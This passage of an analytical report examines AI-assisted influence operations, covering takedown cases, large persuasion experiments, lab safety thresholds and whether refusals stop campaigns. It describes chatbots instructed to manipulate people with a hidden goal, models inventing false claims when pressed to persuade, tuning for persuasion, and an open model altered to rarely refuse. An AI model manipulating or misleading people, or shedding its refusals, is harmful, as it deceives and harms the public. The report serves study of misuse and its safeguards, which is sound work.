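The outlets also differed widely in editorial control. Bot Mutiny, citing reporting by NPR, names the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Daily Kos says its staff do not review community posts before publication. A post there shows that the operators could open an account, but not that the invented journalist convinced an editor. Counting such posts as placements in real media, alongside articles that editors accepted, makes the campaign look somewhat more successful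 than it was.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI could not identify the operators. Their activity resembled the work of a commercial firm hired to run a campaign, but OpenAI did not name a client. The case is evidence that Iranian operators promoted a view of the war, but only weak evidence that the Iranian government paid them to.

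### PRISONBREAK, the campaign against Iran's government

Linvill's team at Clemson also found the first 37 accounts of a network that pushed in the opposite direction. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) named it PRISONBREAK and traced more than 50 fake profiles on X in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab. The accounts dated from 2023 but posted almost nothing until January 2025, when they began urging Iranians to overthrow the government.

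On 23 June 2025, during its twelve-day war with Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. At 11:52, one PRISONBREAK account reported an explosion. At 12:05, while the bombing continued, another posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the prison entrance. The earliest genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers found on X was posted a minute later. Several international news outlets published the fake as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated.

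From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, saying the attack was about to end and the area was safe. Iranian authorities later said 80 people were killed at the prison. Most of the calls to go there had almost no audience, but one, posted with a professionally edited video, got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The network failed to bring a crowd to the prison. If it had succeeded, people would have walked towards a site that Israel had bombed minutes earlier.

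Before the strike, the network had asked Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies each night at eight, and it posted videos of people supposedly doing so. The videos drew 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than the accounts usually got. The operators had shared posts with large communities on X and may have paid to promote them, so the views may not reflect genuine interest. A later video showed AI versions of three well-known Iranian singers performing a protest song whose words the operators had changed into a call for revolution. It had 466 YouTube views when the researchers wrote their report.

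Fittarelli and colleagues judged the best of several explanations to be that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, ran the network directly. Their main evidence is timing. Making a fake video of the strike and posting it during the strike would have been very hard without advance knowledge. This inference is reasonable but weaker than the evidence in Anthropic's Iranian cases, because the researchers had no private account records and could not name the agency. They identified AI content from errors such as blurred bodies and duplicated tattoos, which do not reveal whose model made it.

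### The cases side by side

OpenAI had reported similar cases earlier. *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably run from China, that generated short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. News sites in Latin America published the articles, many of which criticised the United States. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI said this was the first time it had seen a Chinese actor plant long articles in the region's mainstream media. In *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), Chinese-language users posed as staff of organisations interested in geopolitics and used ChatGPT to translate their messages to strangers into English.

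The table also includes the recurring Russian campaign in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) and the two clusters in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The table covers only a selection of cases. OpenAI presented six influence cases in June 2025 alone, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added four more in February, including a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations". The table also leaves out the reports Google, Microsoft and Meta publish on operations they find. A dash means the table gives no category for the case, though the investigators may have assigned one.

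| Case | Reported by | Who was behind it | What the model did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Latin America | OpenAI | Operators in Russia; employer unknown | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts | 5 |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Anthropic | Politology, a Russian influence organisation | Scripts, contracts, criteria for scoring staff | 4 |
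| "Bogus Bylines" | OpenAI | Operators in Iran; client unknown | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Three propaganda bodies | Anthropic | Iranian state institutions | Manuals, personas, plans, posts | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | Anthropic | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | UN testimony, dossiers, false human-rights reports | 3 |
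| Fake Bengali news | Anthropic | One operator in Bangladesh; no proven party link | Headlines, false stories, image prompts | 3 |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Operators in Russia | Promotion of a fake think tank | 3, lower end |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | LKM Company, a French agency; clients unknown | Rewrote news with a political slant | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | BBS, a Turkish technology company | Voter targeting, fake-account software | 2 |
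| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Anthropic | People linked to an exiled opposition movement | Live chats in the activist's style, profiles of contacts | 2 |
| Kenyan political posts | Anthropic | One operator; no evidence of government involvement | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| Russian state-media newsdesks | Anthropic | Staff and contractors of state outlets | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None given |
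| PRISONBREAK, Iran | Fittarelli and colleagues | Most likely an Israeli agency or its contractor | Fake videos and images; model unknown | – |
| "Sponsored Discontent" | OpenAI | Operators probably in China | English comments, Spanish articles | – |
| "VAGue Focus" | OpenAI | Chinese-language operators | Posts and translated messages from invented staff | – |
| "Stop News" | OpenAI | Operators in Russia, apparently a marketing company | Content for Africa and Britain | – |
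| US debates on data centres and tariffs | OpenAI | Two clusters, probably in China | Posts, images, work reports | – |

Only four of Anthropic's nine cases trace back to a government or its institutions: the Russian radio station, the Russian newsdesks, the Iranian bodies and the Emirati campaign. The Emirati user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote statements on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the Emirates. Anthropic's overview describes testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its case study Anthropic could not confirm that any of it reached its intended audience.

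PRISONBREAK is the only case in the table that investigators trace to a democratic government. It was reported by outside researchers who had no access to any lab's records. They could not tell which company's model the operators had used, so nobody could cut off the operators' access to it.

### Much of the work was office work

Across these cases, operators used models to run their organisations as well as to write propaganda. They had Claude draft employment contracts in Bangui and manuals in Mashhad. The operators of "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" had ChatGPT write reports for their superiors or clients. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had it polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection. They also asked it for code to automate logins and help tidying lists of usernames.

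An ordinary explanation is that influence operations are workplaces with managers who want to see results, and many people use AI for office paperwork. Operators also had an incentive to exaggerate in the reports. Claiming credit for graffiti in Buenos Aires may impress a superior who cannot check the claim, and a model makes it quicker to write and more polished.

But takedown reports probably overstate how common this is. Documents that name an institution or set out a plan help a lab's investigators recognise an operation. An operator who asks only for translations of short, harmless-looking posts gives them much less evidence. The operations that labs catch and explain are therefore likely to be those whose staff put the most incriminating documents into the model. More careful services may use the same models without ever appearing in the reports.

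### Where the reach came from

Most operations that reached people outside their own networks did so through broadcasters and news outlets. Radio Lengo Songo already had listeners, and RT and Sputnik had established channels. "Dark Clark" reached the Peruvian and Polish press, and PRISONBREAK's fake video spread furthest when newsrooms republished it. Fake accounts did much worse. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and amplified them with more than 250 commenting accounts, but got little visible response.

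OpenAI found the same pattern in the 30 operations it studied. Those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is partly because the Breakout Scale gives a high score to any placement in mainstream media, however few people read the article. But evidence that doesn't depend on the scale also supports the pattern, since fake accounts got few likes and replies and state broadcasters already had audiences.

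Timing helped as well. The fake water warning circulated during protests, PRISONBREAK's video appeared during an air strike, and the attacks on Sandu came before an election. At such moments people want news faster than journalists can check it. A government may know in advance that a strike or an emergency announcement is coming, an advantage that a private propagandist with the same model lacks.

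For a lab, the customer's means of distribution therefore matter at least as much as the wording of the request. In Anthropic's cases, a state broadcaster's captions reached Russian airwaves while fifty Kenyan tweets stayed in Category One, even though a stranger asking for tweets may look more harmful than a broadcaster asking for help with captions.

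## Estimating what a model adds to an influence operation

An operation's effect is roughly the product of three numbers: how many messages it sends, how many real people read each message, and what share of those readers change their minds. A state broadcaster and an unknown account with fifty tweets differ mainly in how many people read each message. A model mainly raises the number of messages, which achieves little if either of the other two numbers is close to zero.

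### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An operator publishes 10,000 posts from fake accounts, and 20 real people see each one, for 200,000 views in total. If one view in 1,000 changes somebody's mind, the operation changes 200 minds. The table shows what happens when the operator uses a model to write twice as many posts, and compares this with a single radio broadcast.

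| Illustrative case | Messages | Genuine readers or listeners per message | People moved, at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 10,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Twice the posts, and each finds new readers | 20,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Twice the posts, but the same readers share them | 20,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Twice the posts, but hardly anyone reads them | 20,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| One radio broadcast | 1 | 500,000 | 500 |

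Doubling the output doubles the effect only if the extra posts reach extra readers. An account's followers have limited time, so a second batch of posts may compete with the first. If only one post in ten has a reader, the operator has to write another 10,000 posts to persuade one more person. The radio station, with a single script, persuades more people than any of the fake-account campaigns.

The calculation leaves some things out. The 200,000 views could come from 5,000 people who each saw 40 posts, in which case the operation could have persuaded at most 5,000 people. Some readers also matter more than others. "Dark Clark" reached the Peruvian and Polish press through a few schools, and an editor or minister who believes a forgery can help an operation more than thousands of ordinary readers can. Finally, some messages, such as PRISONBREAK's calls to walk to a prison during an air strike,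 are dangerous even if very few people act on them.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Only some of the 200 people in the first row count towards the model's added effect. Suppose the people behind the fake accounts could have written 5,000 posts by hand, which would have moved 100 people. The model then accounts for the other 100. The radio station's staff write a script every day, so it would have had one anyway. If the model's script is no more persuasive than theirs, it adds nothing, although the broadcast moves 500 people. If it is a tenth more persuasive, it adds 50.

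A lab can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same customer, depending on what it asks. To judge how much harm its model would cause, it should look at the added effect, and by that measure the radio station is a minor problem. To judge what kind of operation it would be working for, it should look at the total, which makes the station the worst customer in the table. Both questions are reasonable, but a small added effect doesn't show that the operation itself is harmless.

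A model can also help an operation reach more people. A Russian-speaking operator who uses one to write good Spanish gains a new audience. The operators of "Bogus Bylines" used ChatGPT to write to editors as well as to write the articles. If a fluent email persuades one editor to run an article that 50,000 people read, that article reaches as many people as 2,500 of the posts in the first row of the table.

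### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*Science* and *Nature* published the two largest recent studies of AI persuasion in December 2025. Both tested conversations between a person and a chatbot. One of the researchers announced the studies together in Rand (2025), *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*.

The *Science* study first appeared that July as a preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, paid 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up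 to ten. On average, they completed seven turns in nine minutes.

Across the conditions the researchers tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They varied one thing at a time to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
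| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Tuning an open model for persuasion | 2.3 |
| The same tuning on commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained a model after its basic training mattered more. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, yet the newer one was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues projected that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points, less than GPT-4o gained from one update.

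To tune for persuasion, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. A government with modest resources could do the same without any lab's permission. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations didn't make them noticeably more persuasive.

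The models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims. Each additional claim went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. Models persuaded less when told to use techniques from the psychology of persuasion, either appealing to the participant's own moral values or listening sympathetically before arguing, than when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

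The small effect of personalisation matters for customers like GoLaxy, which advertised its profiles of individuals' values and vulnerabilities. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' age, gender, party, ideology and written reasons for their opinion, and no method of using this information added more than a point. Other researchers have found larger effects from messages that AI tailored to a person's psychological profile, so the question remains open. But profiles also help an operator decide whom to contact. GoLaxy filtered Hong Kong accounts to find the right readers, which the experiments did not test.

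### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to argue with facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, tuning and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out disagreeing. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

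The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The likelier explanation is that a model pressed for many facts runs out of true ones and starts making false claims. A lab therefore can't assume that an honest model is a weak persuader, and a government that wants a truthful campaign can't tell a chatbot to be convincing and publish its output unchecked.

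*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments run during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, plus one on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the election experiments, which measured opinions of the candidates, participants had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

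In the United States, a chat of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. This is less than half the average effect in the British study, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about Donald Trump than about most policies, though the studies also differ in other ways. The effect is still larger than campaign videos usually achieve. About a third of it remained more than a month later, compared with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month in the British study.

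Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that these models also made false claims, even when the researchers had told them to be truthful, and that they made more of them when arguing for right-wing positions.

### A 2026 test of manipulation

Both studies measured persuasion of any kind. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) specifically examined manipulation, which included stirring up guilt and inventing a deadline. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India to find out whether the model would manipulate them and whether the manipulation worked.

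Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read information cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The rest talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

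On public policy, both chatbots changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but did not get significantly more people to donate. The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to, but the two versions were about equally effective. A lab that counts manipulative phrases in a customer's requests may therefore learn little about how well the campaign would work.

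Results differed by subject and country. On supplements, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Much of the state activity in takedown reports targets Africa and Latin America, where none of these experiments took place.

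### Paid conversations and passing posts

The static messages in the British experiments are closer to a social media post than a conversation is. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that reading a 200-word message moved opinion by an average of about seven points, which could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. For a rough comparison, suppose that seven readers in 100 changed their minds completely. The 200,000 views in the worked example would then move 14,000 people instead of 200.

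The true figure is probably much closer to 200. The participants were paid to read the message and then asked about it straight away. Someone scrolling through a feed may stop for a second or not at all, and a platform may count a view merely because the post appeared on the screen. The British participants also heard only the chatbot's case, whereas a Moldovan voter who sees a false story about Maia Sandu may see her party's denial an hour later. For the first experiment, the researchers chose policies with moderate public support so that opinions had room to move in either direction.

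Hackenburg and colleagues also question how many people would keep up a long political argument with a chatbot outside a survey. Their participants stayed longer than they had to, which suggests that some enjoyed the conversation, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but the targets of a covert operation don't know this. The difference could make an operation more or less persuasive than the experiments suggest. Targets may be less on guard with a persona who seems to be a neighbour, or they may pay less attention to a stranger than to a chatbot they had agreed to talk to.

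The experiments apply most directly to requests for invented personas that chat with people, like the 100 or more that GoLaxy planned for Taiwan. Suppose such personas write to 100,000 people and 2% of them talk for as long as the paid participants did. If each of those 2,000 conversations moves opinion by ten points, the total is equivalent to 200 people changing their minds completely. At nine minutes each, a human operator could hold the same conversations in about 300 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work, so at this scale the model mostly saves wages.

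If the personas wrote to ten million people, the conversations would take 30,000 hours, or a year's work for about 17 people. A government can afford 17 salaries, but it may struggle to find 17 people who can pass for locals, and Chinese vendors already lack staff with the language skills. The model therefore adds more when the customer is short of fluent speakers. The personas would still have to send ten million messages without the platform detecting them.

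### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

Field evidence on added effect is rare because it requires knowing when an operation started using a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case, using nearly 23,000 articles that DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, published before and after its operators adopted AI tools. BBC journalists and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had exposed the site in December 2023.

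The site's output doubled after it began using AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that when researchers had people read articles from before and after the change, the later ones were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

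The study gives two of the three numbers. The site published twice as many messages, and the change of opinion per reader stayed about the same. The study does not show whether the number of readers also doubled. If it did, the model doubled the operation's effect, but if the same readers merely had more articles to choose from, the model added much less.

A comparison of one site before and after a change could also overstate the model's effect, because the operators may have hired staff or received more money at about the same time. But the result makes sense, because language models rewrite articles quickly and well. It suggests that a model helps an operation that already has writers more with quantity than with quality.

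### One prompt, six accounts

OpenAI's February 2026 report contains something close to a natural experiment on readership. The company had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Telegram channels and X accounts that probably originated in Russia. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In a single prompt, one user asked ChatGPT for a batch of short English comments, and it wrote seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

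The most-viewed of the six tweets had over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed had 57, from an account with 827. Since the same model had written all six in one go, OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts probably explained the difference better than the text's AI origin.

The tweets were not word-for-word copies, and some may have been better written or better timed than others. Follower counts alone do not explain the gap in views, since the larger account had over 700 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views. Popular posts can spread beyond an account's own followers, which would widen the gap. Still, small differences in wording between tweets from one batch seem very unlikely to have multiplied views by 2,600.

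We also don't know how the texts got from ChatGPT to these accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. If the account owners were customers or allies who would have posted something similar anyway, the model added little to the most successful tweet, which came from an account that already had an audience.

The same report describes a campaign that operators linked to Chinese law enforcement ran against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. They did not use ChatGPT for the content, and the campaign had almost no audience. When OpenAI looked, none of its YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the operators, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. This case matches the row of the worked example in which hardly anyone reads the posts, and a better model would have made almost no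 difference.

Another operation in that report involved a user who wrote articles for African readers that praised Russia. The user had one Facebook page with about 3,000 followers and several with almost none, but news sites in Africa published articles under the byline of an invented scholar, Manuel Godsin. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, one category above Rybar, even though Rybar's own channels had far more subscribers. A lab that wants to estimate readership therefore needs audience figures as well as a Breakout category.

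A customer who refuses to name the accounts or outlets that will carry the messages is withholding the largest number in the calculation.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Before releasing a model, some labs test whether it has become dangerously persuasive. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), version 3.1 from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when interacting with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm.

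"Additional" in the threshold means compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold therefore resembles the added effect but uses a different baseline. A lab considering one customer's request compares its model with whatever the customer would use instead, which may be a rival model. Google DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides what safeguards a model needs. If other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, it considers the extra risk from its own model to be lower.

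The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject has only just begun. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, arguing that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself against it. That is plausible for a campaign that spreads over months, but less so for a fake video during an air strike, when newsrooms have only minutes to check it.

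Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may soon reach the main threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test on 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and others read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro changed opinions and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective, and its results did not come near the alert threshold.

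In a later Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues argue that a lab should count a model's manipulative behaviours before release, partly because it can observe those behaviours more reliably than their later effects on users. They also hoped that the behaviours might predict influence, which would make cheap automated tests useful. Their results did not consistently support this, so a lab still has to recruit people to find out how persuasive a model is.

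Google DeepMind still tests its models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a section of about 14 pages on the subject, but the report's tests of safeguards against misuse covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not manipulation. Other developers also assess the risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven risk areas.

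### OpenAI's opposite choice

OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold in April 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the tracked risks. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Under that version, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024.

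The new version tracked only risks that were measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations that find and stop influence operations.

The field evidence gives some support to OpenAI's choice. If an operation's reach depends mostly on accounts and broadcasters, monitoring customers will catch more of the danger than testing how persuasive the model is. A persuasion test would not have distinguished the tweet with 57 views from the one with over 150,000.

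But pre-release tests can detect changes that investigators would probably miss. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI's updates made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and reduced the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. An investigator reading suspicious conversations would be unlikely to notice a change of that size, because it affects every customer at once. The researchers needed thousands of paid participants to measure it. A lab that doesn't run such tests may change how persuasive its product is without knowing.

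### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has since asked labs to assess this risk again. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code names four risks that signatories must assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

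The code describes harmful manipulation as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It singles out long exchanges and cases where people can't reasonably detect the influence. This description fits a network of personas that chat with people better than it fits a batch of tweets. Google and OpenAI have both signed the code. By signing, OpenAI promised European regulators that it would assess manipulation, months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

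The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this directly, since significantly harming participants would be unethical. They look for small harms instead, such as a poor choice between two fictional supplements, and treat these as a warning of larger ones. A lab has to extrapolate in a similar way when it uses a test on paid volunteers to judge a model's effect on an election campaign.

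These thresholds concern severe harm on a large scale, so a model can pass every test and still be useful to an influence operation. The Russian-linked site that Wack and colleagues studied doubled its output with the AI tools of 2023. If a model passes, the lab can conclude that it is unlikely to overwhelm people's judgement by itself. To decide about a particular ministry, the lab still needs the ministry's audience figures and a reasonable estimate of what its staff would produce without the model.

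## Judging whether a refusal changes the outcome

Operators who lose access to one lab's model can usually continue by opening an account with a rival, downloading an open-weight model or hiring writers. Some therefore argue that refusing is pointless, because the campaign will run anyway and the lab will give up revenue, and perhaps the chance to monitor the operators, without protecting anyone.

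The strength of this argument depends on how likely the operators are to find a replacement, how useful the replacement is and how much of the campaign they lose while switching. In the illustrative fake-account campaign from the last section, a model added 100 changed minds. If the operators are certain to find a replacement that is 90% as useful, and lose no time switching, a refusal prevents 10 of those 100. If they lose half the campaign while switching, it prevents 55. If they also have only a 50% chance of finding a replacement, it prevents about 78 on average. The general formula is E × (1 − p × q × (1 − d)), where E is the number of changed minds the model would have added, p is the chance of finding a replacement, q is the replacement's relative usefulness and d is the share of the campaign lost while switching.

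Nobody has measured p, q and d for a real operation, but a few well-documented cases give some idea of them.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the user proposed a plan in six parts:

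- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack her stance on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts of foreign residents
- stir up anger about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- direct public anger at US tariffs, and so away from China
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped responding. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered every part of the plan except Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also included a hashtag that OpenAI then found in use on X, Blogspot and Pixiv from late October. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by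 about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

The operators seem to have found other tools easily. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them. The hashtag, which means "right-wing symbiont", was slightly unnatural Japanese, which may be a sign of lower quality. In November, accounts began posting the same memes under a more idiomatic version. A good language model could have corrected the phrase before launch, though a Japanese speaker could have done so too.

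The campaign described in the last section had almost no audience, and its tweets typically got no likes or replies. The refusal does not deserve credit for this, because low reach was normal for the user's unit. The user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. The platforms' quick removal of many of the unit's accounts probably hurt the Takaichi campaign more than the loss of ChatGPT's advice.

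### "Cyber special operations"

The user's status reports were about a much larger programme, which the user called "cyber special operations". One draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and other drafts mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

Much of this work hardly needs a language model. The user described operators who disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The user also said operators filed thousands of abuse reports to get X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, a critic. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that searches for his name brought up impostors. It also found traces of a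 2023 campaign that spread a fake obituary of Jie Lijian, a living dissident.

When the teams did use AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, they seem to have relied mainly on open-weight models running on their own machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI could not verify this. If it is true, no foreign lab can withdraw those models, and p is close to one for an organisation like this.

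But the user still had an American company's chatbot edit confidential police documents, which is an odd risk to take if the local models were just as good. One person's habits are thin evidence, but they suggest that q was below one even for office prose.

ChatGPT also polished a report on the campaign it had refused to help plan. This was a gap in the refusal, but OpenAI learned from the report that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI later banned the account.

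### The operator who moved from ChatGPT to Claude

OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) provides the best evidence that cutting off an operator can slow it down. The operator used OpenAI's models to invent personas, analyse other people's posts, draft replies in many languages and proofread them. About 150 accounts on X and Facebook posted the results. Many of the posts praised Azerbaijan's government, but the topics varied so much that OpenAI suspected the operator was a commercial service.

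OpenAI banned the operator in early June 2024. The accounts OpenAI had identified then went silent through the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some resumed posting in late August, and a few of their new posts showed signs of text from AI models other than OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the operation's heavy reliance on AI had made it "unusually vulnerable", because one ban broke many parts of it at once.

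The ban may not fully explain why the accounts went quiet. OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, and a client's contract may have ended. Their silence also removed little threat to the public, since the largest following OpenAI found on X was 222 and posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. This operator reached almost nobody even with full use of a leading lab's models, which is another reason not to credit ChatGPT's refusal for the Takaichi campaign's failure.

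The operator later turned up using another lab's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the comments and decided when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though nothing went viral. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link. In October 2025, OpenAI said Anthropic's report had enabled it to connect the service to the A2Z operator.

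Within a year of the ban, the operator was running a more automated system on a rival's model. We don't know that the ban caused the move, since the operator may have used both companies' models all along. But it is a clear example of substitution between labs. Such substitution is limited when the second lab also refuses, as Anthropic did when it banned the operator too. A tip from OpenAI about a returning user also led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator who wrote tweets in batches of 50. If several labs refuse and tell each other whom they have refused, p falls for anyone who depends on hosted models.

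### CopyCop and its own servers

An operator who runs a downloaded model doesn't need a lab's permission. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network, also known as Storm-1516, that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, many posing as local news outlets. Recorded Future judged that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's AI servers.

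The servers probably run an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that other people altered so that it rarely refuses. Recorded Future inferred this because Dougan spoke of using uncensored Llama models, a television interview showed a script that calls software for running models locally, and a login page for such models appeared on a site connected to him.

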